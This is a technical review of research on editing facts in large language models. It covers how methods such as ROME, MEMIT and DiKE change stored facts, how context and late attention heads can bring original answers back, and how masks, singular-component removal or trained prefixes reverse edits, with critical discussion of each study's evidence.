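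The most direct attempt to protect the subject's other attributes is DiKE, which Zhang, Zhou and colleagues introduced in *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (2025). DiKE trains a small network to split a subject's vector into a part related to the edited relation and a part that carries the subject's other attributes. The editor then searches only for a change to the related part. It also replaces MEMIT's weight change $\Delta$ with

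$$(W_3^TW_3 + I)^{-1}\Delta,$$

where $W_3$ is the matrix that reads the unrelated part from the subject's vector. This shrinks the edit most in the directions that $W_3$ amplifies most. A component that $W_3$ would stretch threefold shrinks to a tenth of its size, while a component that $W_3$ ignores passes unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues tested DiKE on new questions about other relations of the edited subject. The unedited GPT-J scored 87.6%, ROME 50.3% and DiKE 71.3%. In Llama3-8B, the scores were 80.9%, 53.0% and 70.6%. DiKE avoided more than half of ROME's loss without any penalty on attention, which supports the view that content matters but doesn't prove it. Changing the subject vector also changes how much attention it receives, and this study didn't measure drift or test SADR either. On CounterFact paraphrases in GPT-J, DiKE scored 96.1%, compared with 99.7% for ROME, a loss similar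 to SADR's.

DiKE also performed better when a batch contained up to eight facts about one subject, while ROME's results fell sharply. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) likewise argues that successive edits to one subject interfere with each other because editing methods rely too heavily on subject information.

A simpler remedy is to give the editor some of the subject's other facts to preserve. Zhang and colleagues tried this with MEMIT, and the score on other relations in GPT-J rose from 59.7% to 65.9%, still below DiKE's. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) builds such constraints systematically. When its method changes the president of the USA, it holds the capital, currency, language and continent fixed, and adds the facts that should change with the president, such as the first lady.

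## Original answers that return through late attention heads

After an edit, a model may give the new answer to the edited prompt and its paraphrases but return to the original answer when other text comes before the prompt. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) calls this superficial editing and traces it partly to a few late attention heads, which editors such as ROME and MEMIT leave unchanged.

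### Contexts that bring the old answer back

Let $x$ be a prompt that asks for the edited fact, $o$ the original object, $o^*$ the new one, and $a$ text placed before $x$. An edit is superficial if the edited model answers $o^*$ when given $x$ alone but $o$ when given $a$ followed by $x$.

Xie and colleagues used three kinds of context, all of which name the original answer: a short Wikipedia summary of the original object, the original object repeated several times, and a question that asks whether the original fact is true. In one example, an edit changes the location of the Canadian broadcaster CTV's headquarters from Toronto to London, and the context describes Toronto.

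They tested seven editors on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and on the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct, apparently editing one fact at a time. The table shows how often LLaMA3-8B-Instruct gave the original answer on CounterFact facts. The first column of scores instead shows ordinary edit success, which varied slightly between the sets of facts used for the three contexts.

| Editor | Edit success | Wikipedia summary | Repetition | Question |
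|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 49.5% | 30.7% | 29.1% |
| MEND | 98–100% | 35.2% | 34.5% | 33.7% |
| ROME | 100% | 55.0% | 61.7% | 38.4% |
| ROME, stabilized version | 97–99% | 55.0% | 64.4% | 40.5% |
| MEMIT | 100% | 52.8% | 40.2% | 37.2% |
| PMET | 95–100% | 70.3% | 66.7% | 39.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 100% | 72.5% | 68.2% | 34.5% |

These rates don't show how often edits fail in ordinary use, because the facts were not a random sample. Xie and colleagues kept only cases in which the original answer had returned after an edit with ROME, MEMIT or MEND, and pooled the cases from all three. This selection should raise the rates for those three editors. PMET and AlphaEdit were not used to select cases, so their higher rates with the first two contexts are more striking.

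The ranking of editing methods also changes between models. With the Wikipedia summaries, MEMIT edits reverted to the original answer in 34.5% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 74.2% in the 14-billion-parameter model, while the rate for ROME edits stayed between 56% and 60%.

A low rate does not always mean a better edit, because an editor that spreads the new answer to many prompts will also produce it in more contexts. In the set with Wikipedia summaries, fine-tuning and MEND kept the original answer for only about half of the neighbouring facts, compared with 89% for AlphaEdit and 90% for PMET.

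### A weaker new answer at the subject

To find where the context acts, Xie and colleagues ran the edited model on the plain prompt and on the prompt with its context. They then copied one vector at a time from the run with context into the run without it. Copying the vector at the last subject token in early layers lowered the probability of the new answer, while copying the one at the final token in late layers made the original answer more probable than the new one.

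The late effect is unsurprising, as it is in causal tracing. The early effect is consistent with the math of locate-then-edit methods, because words before the subject change the subject's key and so weaken the edit. Using the logit lens, Xie and colleagues found that the context lowered the new answer's probability at the last subject token, for example in layers 5 to 15 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct.

It is less clear whether the original answer also becomes stronger there. Xie and colleagues conclude that it hardly does, because it ranked below the new answer in the early layers when the context was present. But testing this requires comparing the original answer's strength with and without the context. The ranking is also weak evidence that the original answer is absent, since neither answer ranked near the top and Geva and colleagues found that heads can extract answers that rank very low there.

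### Finding and removing the heads

Xie and colleagues applied the logit lens at the final token to the input and output of each MLP and each attention output matrix. The original answer was less probable in every MLP's output than in its input, but in some late attention layers it was more probable in the output. They infer that late attention brings the original answer back.

Comparing inputs with outputs is hard to interpret, because an MLP's input is the whole residual stream and its output is only one addition to it. The input to the attention output matrix isn't yet in the residual stream's coordinates, so the lens has no clear meaning there. Zeroing whole layers gives better evidence. When Xie and colleagues zeroed the output of selected late attention layers, such as layer 27 in LLaMA3-8B-Instruct after a ROME edit, the original answer no longer overtook the new one in the final token's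 vector.

They then scored each head by applying the logit lens to its output alone:

$$\text{score}(l,h) = P_{\text{lens}}\big(o \mid W_O^{(l,h)}x^{(l,h)}\big).$$

Here $x^{(l,h)}$ is the weighted sum of values that head $h$ in layer $l$ computes, and $W_O^{(l,h)}$ is that head's part of the attention output matrix. A score of 0.1 means the head's output, read by itself, gives the original answer a probability of 10%. Xie and colleagues chose 0.1 as the threshold to avoid missing important heads while including few irrelevant ones. They set the output of every head that scored above 0.1 to zero and ran the model on the prompts with contexts.

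To look inside the heads, they used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into separate input and output directions:

$$W_O^{(l,h)}x = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i^Tx)\,u_i.$$

Each $u_i$ is a direction in which the head can write, and the factor $\sigma_i(v_i^Tx)$ sets how much it writes in that direction for the input $x$. Xie and colleagues dropped each direction in turn and measured how much this lowered the original answer's score under the logit lens. They then removed the most important 5% to 20% of directions while the model ran. A head in LLaMA3-8B-Instruct has at most 128 directions, so 5% is about six.

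The table gives average probabilities (in per cent) in LLaMA3-8B-Instruct before and after each removal. The starting values differ slightly between the experiments on heads and on directions, probably because they used different sets of prompts.

| Editor | What was removed | Original answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Heads scoring above 0.1 | 57.17 → 35.58 | 16.49 → 20.71 |
| ROME | Heads scoring above 0.3 | 57.17 → 37.58 | 16.49 → 20.90 |
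| ROME | Top 10% of directions | 61.41 → 48.64 | 16.12 → 22.65 |
| ROME | Top 20% of directions | 61.41 → 43.41 | 16.12 → 25.11 |
| MEMIT | Heads scoring above 0.1 | 56.90 → 37.36 | 15.68 → 18.38 |
| MEMIT | Heads scoring above 0.3 | 56.90 → 42.99 | 15.68 → 19.88 |
| MEMIT | Top 10% of directions | 57.42 → 44.42 | 17.05 → 23.48 |
| MEMIT | Top 20% of directions | 57.42 → 39.30 | 17.05 → 25.84 |

Removing heads reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The original answer was still more probable on average than the new one, including in both Qwen models. With ROME in LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, the original answer's probability fell by 21.6 points but the new answer's rose by only 4.2, so about four-fifths of the lost probability went to other words. Removing directions was more precise, since the new answer gained about half of what the original lost.

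In LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, a few heads account for most of the effect of ROME edits, and raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.3 hardly changed the result. Xie and colleagues decomposed six heads after ROME edits, all in layers 23 to 31, and the five they decomposed after MEMIT edits were among these six. The heads are therefore probably part of how the original model produces such answers, rather than a product of one editor.

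The experiment has no control in which random heads are removed. Xie and colleagues selected heads because they write the original answer, so removing them should make that answer less likely regardless of where the heads got it. Removing equally active late heads with low scores would show how much of the effect is specific to the selected heads.

The singular-vector results have a similar weakness. In head 20 of layer 27, the top 5% of directions put the original answer among their five highest-scoring tokens in 64.4% of cases after ROME edits, compared with 4.6% for the new answer. But the selection favoured directions that promote the original answer. Xie and colleagues describe the directions as encapsulating the original knowledge, which overstates the result. The head may use the same direction whenever it promotes "Toronto", whether the information comes from the subject or from the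 context.

The same pattern appeared in LLaMA3.2-3B-Instruct after it was trained to forget facts about particular people and things. An optimized string of text could bring back some of the forgotten answers. Removing the top 10% of directions from the heads involved lowered the average probability of these answers from 53.95% to 28.97%. This extends the result beyond locate-then-edit methods, but it doesn't show where the heads get the answer.

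### Storing, reading or copying

A late head that writes "Toronto" after the edit may map CTV's name to Toronto using its own weights. It may instead read Toronto from the vector at "CTV", where the edit outweighed the old information without erasing it. Or it may copy the word from the context. Only the first two explanations would mean that the edit left the original fact in the model.

The models may well be copying the original answer, since every context in these tests names it. Repetition is especially hard to interpret. Scialanga and colleagues note that one of their own repetitive test prompts often made models repeat the input.

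One of Xie and colleagues' results also suggests that the context helps the original answer return. When they copied only the subject's vector into a run without the context, the new answer became weaker, but the original answer apparently did not overtake it. The original answer did overtake it when they copied the final token's vector, which the model had computed with direct access to the context. This isn't conclusive, because they changed only one layer at a time and later tokens may already have received information from the subject.

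Three changes to the experiment would distinguish between the explanations. The first replaces Toronto in the context with a third city, such as Vancouver. The second keeps the description of Toronto but stops the selected heads from attending to it. The third uses a context that names no city and removes the early MLP outputs at the subject, which are thought to supply its attributes. The table gives the expected output of the head in each case.

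| How the head gets "Toronto" | Vancouver in the context | No attention to the context | No city in the context, no early MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies it from the context | Vancouver | Not Toronto | Not Toronto |
| Reads it from the subject's vector | Toronto | Toronto | Not Toronto |
| Maps the name to it in its own weights | Toronto | Toronto | Toronto |

The last change is the least reliable because early MLPs may also help identify the subject, and a head can't retrieve the answer without that information. Splitting each head's output by the token it came from, as Chughtai and colleagues did in unedited models, would help.

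*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) used part of this design to study competing answers. It gave models a false capital in the context, so that copying and memory led to different cities, whereas both lead to Toronto in Xie and colleagues' tests. Reversing and weakening the output of a single memory head (multiplying it by −0.7) switched 86% of the memorized answers to the city in the context.

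The token a head attends to doesn't show which answer the head promotes. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, the heads that promoted a false answer in the prompt attended to that answer. The heads that favoured the true answer also attended to the false one, but lowered its score. An answer can also be copied from the subject's name. *Tracing Facts or just Copies* (2025) found that 62.3% of the sentences in the dataset it re-examined had the correct answer inside the subject, and it tested the remaining sentences separately.

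### Contexts that only hint at the answer

*Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025) has the best available control for copying. Some of its contexts name the original answer, while others contain only a related word. For example, if an edit changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer, a related context may mention FIBA, the international basketball federation. An edit counts as successful only if the new answer appears in the next 50 tokens and the original doesn't. The table shows the results after 1,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B-Instruct.

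| Editor | No context | Context names the original answer | Context has a related word | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 90.9% | 46.4% | 72.7% | 34.7% |
| PMET | 79.1% | 36.0% | 57.6% | 47.5% |
| JEEP | 73.5% | 35.9% | 56.0% | 41.0% |
| EMMET | 94.2% | 78.0% | 90.5% | 14.7% |
| CoRE | 92.4% | 55.4% | 83.1% | 34.8% |

With MEMIT, naming the original answer in the context lowered the score by 44.5 points, and using a related word instead lowered it by 18.2. Copying can't directly explain the second drop, because the context doesn't contain the original answer. The drop could still come from association, without any leftover memory about Jordan. The unedited model gave the edit's new answer in 1.3% of cases without a context, 13.0% after a word related to that answer, and 40.1% when the context named it. A context can therefore promote an answer that the model never stored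 for that subject.

The success of an edit also depends on the kind of context. In a further test with MEMIT, Park and colleagues checked only the first ten tokens of output. Edits succeeded 86.5% of the time when the context contained words related to the original answer, slightly below the 88.2% for random words. When the context came from the user in a chat, the rates were 73.9% and 85.2%. An edit that works in plain text may therefore be less reliable in conversation.

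CoRE, Park and colleagues' editor, extends MEMIT and changes only MLP weights. While searching for the new value, it puts combinations of the subject, the original answer and the new answer before the prompt, and penalizes differences between the internal vectors that these prefixes produce. CoRE scored 9.0 points higher than MEMIT when the context contained the original answer and 10.4 points higher when it contained a related word. Scores on neighbouring facts and MMLU hardly changed. After these edits, the final token also attended less to words related to the original answer. A better edit at the storage site can thus prevent some reversions without changing the heads' weights, though in LLaMA3-8B-Instruct many edits still failed when the context contained the original answer.

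EMMET's edits held up best in the tested contexts, but the model's MMLU score fell from 66.9% before editing to 15.1% after, so EMMET is not a solution. JEEP also edits late MLPs, yet when the context named the original answer, it lost about the same share of its successful edits as MEMIT. Adding late MLP edits does not seem to be enough to protect the new fact.

### The cost of removing heads, and later work

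Xie and colleagues don't measure how removing the heads affects other prompts. Removal could do a lot of damage, because a head that writes Toronto here may also help the model answer correct questions about Toronto, or write other cities for other subjects. Switching off heads made right answers less likely in Yu and Ananiadou's trials. A fair test of head removal as a remedy would measure its effect on unedited facts with the same relation, questions about documents in the prompt, and general ability.

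Zeroing heads also gives only a rough estimate of their importance. *One Mask to Rule Them All* cites earlier evidence that later layers partly compensate when researchers disable a layer. Some of the original answer's remaining probability could come from this compensation, and some from heads below the threshold. Xie and colleagues leave a fix to future work and suggest changing the weights of late attention layers or steering their outputs.

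*Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from* (2026) reports that a series of edits can change how much a model relies on an external document, even for facts that nobody edited. In a heavily edited model, an old answer might also return partly because the edits changed how the model uses context in general. Testing the same kinds of context on unedited facts would check this. The explanation is less relevant to Xie and colleagues' results if each of their models held only one edit.

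Nobody appears to have tested a joint editor from 2026 on Xie and colleagues' contexts. Of the editors they tried, PMET is the closest to a joint editor, but it changes only MLP weights. Testing IntAttn-Edit would be more direct, though it edits early attention layers and so would leave the weights of the heads in layers 23 to 31 unchanged.

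## Reversing many edits with one mask

Text in front of a prompt can bring back an edited model's original answer, partly through late attention heads that the edit left unchanged. Removing some of the edited weights can also bring it back. In *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026), Holmov, Youssef and colleagues removed the same set of weights after thousands of different edits, and in most cases the model went back to preferring its original answer. They conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress facts rather than overwrite them. On their account, an edit writes an amplified signal that later attention layers read too strongly, and this keeps the original fact from reaching the output.

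### Training one mask on 3,000 edits

The mask is a grid of zeros and ones with the same shape as the edited MLP matrix. Multiplying the two entry by entry sets some weights to zero and leaves the others as they were after the edit. Holmov and colleagues made 3,000 separate ROME edits to CounterFact facts and kept the edited matrix from each. During training they loaded the matrix that belonged to each fact, applied the same mask every time, and adjusted only the mask. (Its entries could lie anywhere between 0 and 1 until the end, when a threshold turned them into zeros and ones.)

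Let $o$ be the original object, $o^*$ the new one, $x$ the prompt and $s$ the share of weights removed. The loss is

$$\mathcal L = \beta\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{KL}} + \max(0,\;s-0.10) + \max\Big(0,\;3-\log\frac{P(o\mid x)}{P(o^*\mid x)}\Big).$$

The KL term measures how far the masked model's predictions are from the unedited model's. The middle term penalizes removing more than 10% of the weights, and the last term applies when the original object is less than about 20 times as probable as the new one. Giving the new object a probability of 50% and the original 5% adds 5.3 to the loss, whereas removing 15% of the weights instead of 10% adds only 0.05. This small penalty may be why the mask for ROME in Qwen2.5-7B removed 15.3%.

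For MEMIT, the researchers edited 1,000 facts in one batch and trained the mask only on the last edited layer. The table gives results for edits the masks were not trained on, 1,700 with ROME and 1,000 with MEMIT. Lower perplexity is better.

| Editor | Model | Weights removed | Original object preferred | Same top token as the unedited model | Perplexity: unedited, edited, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
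| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% | 17.8, 44.5, 25.7 |
| ROME | LLaMA-3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% | 9.5, 9.6, 10.1 |
| ROME | Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% | 7.4, 8.1, 7.8 |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% | 17.8, 17.9, 19.0 |
| MEMIT | LLaMA-3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% | 9.5, 10.8, 12.5 |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% | 7.4, 7.7, 7.7 |

Before masking, the edited models preferred the original object in at most 7.2% of cases, so the mask clearly disables most edits. It is harder to tell whether the mask restores the facts, because a masked model can match the unedited model's top token without recovering the fact. Unedited models often continue these prompts with something other than the original object. In GPT-2 XL with MEMIT, the masked model matched the unedited model's top token more often than it preferred the original object.

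The test facts also come from the same ten relations as the training facts. The 1,700 ROME test facts have only 204 different original objects, many of which probably appeared in training. On ten new relations, the ROME mask made GPT-2 XL prefer the original object in 77% of cases and LLaMA-3.2 3B in 59%. The GPT-2 XL result is good evidence that the mask generalizes, but the LLaMA result is not far above the roughly 50% one might expect from a model that had lost the edit and knew nothing about the fact.

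After ROME edits, LLaMA-3.2 3B gave the new object an average probability of only 0.02%, although successful edits usually bring it close to 100%. This figure may be the probability of a form of the word that the model rarely produces, such as a name without the space before it. If so, the preference scores for this model are less reliable than those for GPT-2 XL, where the average was 87%.

### What the mask removes

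The mask deletes whatever is at the chosen positions, including weights from before the edit. If $W$ is the original matrix, $\Delta$ the edit, $K$ the mask and $\bar K$ the grid with a one at each removed position, then

$$K\odot(W+\Delta) = W+\Delta-\bar K\odot\Delta-\bar K\odot W,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Undoing the edit exactly would mean removing all of $\Delta$ and none of $W$.

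The learned mask seems to cover only a small part of the ROME update's magnitude. Holmov and colleagues report an average size of 18.47 for the whole update in GPT-2 XL and 1.85 at the masked positions. In LLaMA-3.2 3B, the sizes are 3.91 and 0.57. If these are norms, as their scale suggests, the masked positions account for about 1% of the update's squared norm in GPT-2 XL and 2% in LLaMA. A random tenth of the positions would account for about 10%.

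Nearly all of the update therefore stays in the matrix. The mask could still reverse edits by removing a small part of the update, because ROME's formula makes smaller changes in the input directions that the model uses most, and a small change there can have a large effect on the output. Resetting the masked weights to their values before the edit, instead of to zero, would test whether deleting the original weights also matters. The paper makes this comparison for simpler pruning rules but not for the learned mask. When the rule was to prune the largest edited weights, zeroing worked far better than resetting, so deleting original weights probably matters for some masks.

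In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) trained masks of the same kind on edits from MEMIT and four related editors, then applied them to unedited models, where there is no update to remove. In GPT-2 XL, the share of facts recalled correctly fell from 21.7% to between 4.4% and 14.3%, depending on the editor. In GPT-J it fell from 33.0% to between 26.5% and 28.9%, and in Llama-3-8B-Instruct it hardly changed. At least in GPT-2 XL, the masks remove weights that the model needs for ordinary recall.

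Simpler rules have to remove more of the matrix. Zeroing the 30% of positions that the edit changed most reversed over 90% of edits in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2 3B. Pruning by the size of the edited weights required removing about 40% of the matrix in GPT-2 XL and 50% in LLaMA. Rules that remove whole columns had to remove 90% to 100% of it.

The comparison has no random mask, though that control would be easy to run. A random 10% mask should remove only about a tenth of what the edit adds at its own key, which would rarely be enough to reverse the edit. The learned mask is therefore unlikely to work by damaging the layer in general.

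It's less clear that all edits depend on "the same subset of weights", as Holmov and colleagues put it. They trained the mask to reverse many edits at once, and a tenth of this matrix in GPT-2 XL is about a million weights, so many different masks might reverse them. Training two masks on separate sets of edits and comparing their positions would test the claim.

Some evidence suggests that the edits share a common pattern. In GPT-2 XL, the mask removes 74.6% of the weights that feed output dimension 214, and over 40% of those feeding each of the other four most heavily pruned dimensions. ROME edits suppress activity in dimension 214, and the mask brings it back towards normal. Baser and colleagues also found that masks trained on one editor's edits could reverse another's, restoring the unedited model's top prediction in 56% to 79% of cases on average. But all five of their editors compute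 keys and values the way MEMIT does, so the edits should have much in common.

### Does the edit work by drawing attention?

Holmov and colleagues base their argument for suppression on a layer-by-layer logit lens decomposition, similar to Cao and colleagues' post-edit attribution. In GPT-2 XL, the MLP that ROME edited added 4.55 to the answer's score, compared with 0.13 in the unedited model, and attention contributions rose soon after that layer. In LLaMA-3.2 3B, the edited layer's contribution changed little, but attention contributions rose sharply in layers 19 to 21. MEMIT produced similar late rises, in layers 25 to 35 of GPT-2 XL and 17 to 22 of LLaMA.

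Later MLPs contributed about as much as before. The mask removed the extra attention contributions and left the MLP contributions close to normal. Holmov and colleagues infer that later MLPs still process the original fact, and that edits override it by "hijacking" attention.

The measurements don't establish either point. After an edit, the vector at the subject contains the new object, so heads will add more to that object's score even if their attention weights haven't changed. The paper calls this over-attention but doesn't report attention weights.

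Any method that reverses the edit should also reduce attention's contribution to the new object, because the heads then have less information about that object to read. The contribution disappears under the mask, as expected whatever the mechanism of reversal.

Chughtai and colleagues found that MLPs at the final token promote a range of answers that fit the relation, which could also explain the steady MLP contributions. If the original object is radium and the new one krypton, an MLP that promotes chemical elements will favour both, whether or not the model still associates radium with Marie Curie.

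Stronger evidence is that the mask also blocks new edits. When the researchers kept it active during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%, and they concluded that edits need the masked weights. They probably ran this test on GPT-2 XL, which they used for most of their detailed tests.

However, ROME's standard formula solves for a change to the full matrix. If the mask then deletes part of that change, the layer no longer returns the intended value. A solution that uses only the remaining weights may still exist. Even output dimension 214 keeps about a quarter of its inputs, and changing the weights on those inputs could produce any required output as long as the edited key is active there. An editor that took the mask into account might succeed far more often than 38%. This trial also lacks a random mask for comparison.

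If edits need attention drift, the results of SADR also need explaining. When Wang and colleagues used it to penalize the heads that drifted most in GPT-J, the new object still had an average probability above 99% on edited prompts. SADR permits some drift, which may be enough for the edit to work. The decisive experiment would be to restore all the original attention weights on the edited prompt itself and check whether the model still gives the new object.

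### Reversing an edit by removing singular components

In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reverse ROME edits without training or any information about the edited fact. They split the edited matrix into singular components, each a column times a row, like ROME's update, and remove the strongest ones. In GPT-2 XL, the update is so large that it almost coincides with the edited matrix's strongest component (cosine similarity 0.98). The similarity is 0.77 in GPT-J and only 0.20 in Llama-3-8B, where the edit is spread over several components.

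The table gives results for 310 single edits. The last three columns use the number of components that worked best on those same edits.

| Model | Original next token, one component removed | Components removed for best result | Original next token, best result | New object still produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87.1% | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 32.3% | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.5% | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% |
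| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.9% | 13 | 62.9% | 26.1% |

A reversal counts as a success if the model's next token matches the unedited model's, even if that token is not the correct answer. When asked for the country where the band The Evaporators was created, the unedited GPT-2 XL continued with "the same name". The reversed model did the same, so this counts as a success.

Youssef and colleagues can also identify the new object from the edited matrix alone, though not the object it replaced. They feed the model a fixed string of meaningless tokens, load one edited matrix after another, and train the other weights in that layer until the model outputs each matrix's new object. For ROME edits outside the training set, the trained model output the new object in 99.4% of cases in GPT-2 XL, 97.6% in GPT-J, 96.5% in Llama-3-8B and 91.2% in Qwen2.5-7B. With AlphaEdit the rate was below 3%, probably because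 its edits are less prominent in the matrix.

An edit can overwrite a fact and still be reversible, because reversal recovers the earlier output mostly by subtracting the edit. If removing a component removes $\Delta$, the remaining weights are close to the original $W$, and the model will answer as it did before, even if the fact was stored only in $W$. In the earlier 2×2 example, the edit left none of the old output for the key (1, 0), but subtracting the edit restores it completely.

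Researchers can also reverse some edits and leave others in place. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, assume that each edit occupies a small part of the strongest singular components. They train a gate for every entry in those components. The gates shrink the entries that matter for the facts chosen for reversal, and training penalizes changes at tokens other than the last subject token. In tests on GPT-2 XL edited with ROME, the model still gave the edited output for 74% of the facts they meant to leave edited, compared with only 21% when they deleted the components outright.

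This makes it harder to treat an edit as one shared mechanism plus a new word. Edits may have enough in common for one mask to disable most of them, but when the matrix holds a moderate number of edits, they are also distinct enough to remove separately.

### Recovering the answer without changing weights

Baser and colleagues left the edited weights unchanged and trained one set of 16 input vectors, placed before the prompt, to restore the original answers to 1,000 edited facts. The vectors then restored the unedited model's top prediction for 80.1% of other edited facts, compared with 73.1% for the masks and 49.0% for a prefix of ordinary text tokens. These figures are averages over five editors in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

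The prefix can stop most of the update from taking effect without subtracting it from the matrix. Its trained vectors change the subject's key enough to shrink what a MEMIT edit writes there by 82% in GPT-2 XL, 87% in GPT-J and 64% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Given the same prefix, the edited and unedited models had almost identical final vectors, with cosine similarities of about 0.99, compared with 0.66 to 0.80 without it.

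Weakening the edit is not enough to restore the fact, because Baser and colleagues found a comparable drop for facts that the prefix failed to recover. The prefix also raised average recall in unedited models from 35.8% to 55.1%, so some of the recovered answers may be ones the model was unlikely to give before the edit.

These results show that the edited model can still produce the old answer, as suppression predicts, but they don't show where that answer comes from. When the key no longer matches the edit, the edited matrix returns nearly what $W$ would have returned, so the old fact may be coming from the edited matrix itself.

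### The old answer without the edited matrix

To test whether a fact survives elsewhere in the model, an experimenter has to remove the edited matrix's contribution. Two of the results above come close. The rules that prune whole columns reached 90% reversal only after removing almost all of the edited matrix. If this also holds when those weights are set to zero rather than reset, then the rest of the model favors the original object with almost no contribution from the edited layer's MLP.

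Youssef and colleagues found something similar with AlphaEdit, whose edits are spread over many components. In Llama-3-8B, they had to remove the 2,162 strongest of at most 4,096 components from each of the five edited matrices. The model still gave its original next token in 64% of cases. In GPT-2 XL, after they removed 475 of at most 1,600 components, the model did so in 81% of cases.

Both results agree with Hochman and colleagues' finding that a model usually has more than one set of layers that can retrieve a fact. The results suggest that the old answer often doesn't depend on the matrix that the editor rewrote. The scores limit this evidence, since a model can rank the original object above an implausible alternative, or repeat its old next token, without retrieving the fact.

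The original fact's survival in other layers also doesn't show that the edit left the rewritten layer's own memory intact. An edit could overwrite what one MLP returns for the Eiffel Tower while other layers still supply Paris. It would then have overwritten the fact in one layer and suppressed it in the others. Holmov and colleagues argue that suppression explains why edits fail to carry over to related facts, but overwriting one association would also cause this failure if the model stores the related facts separately.

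These experiments also do not show whether the surviving information is in other MLPs or in attention heads. Removing the early MLP outputs at the last subject token as well would help distinguish these possibilities, both here and for the late heads that bring back old answers.
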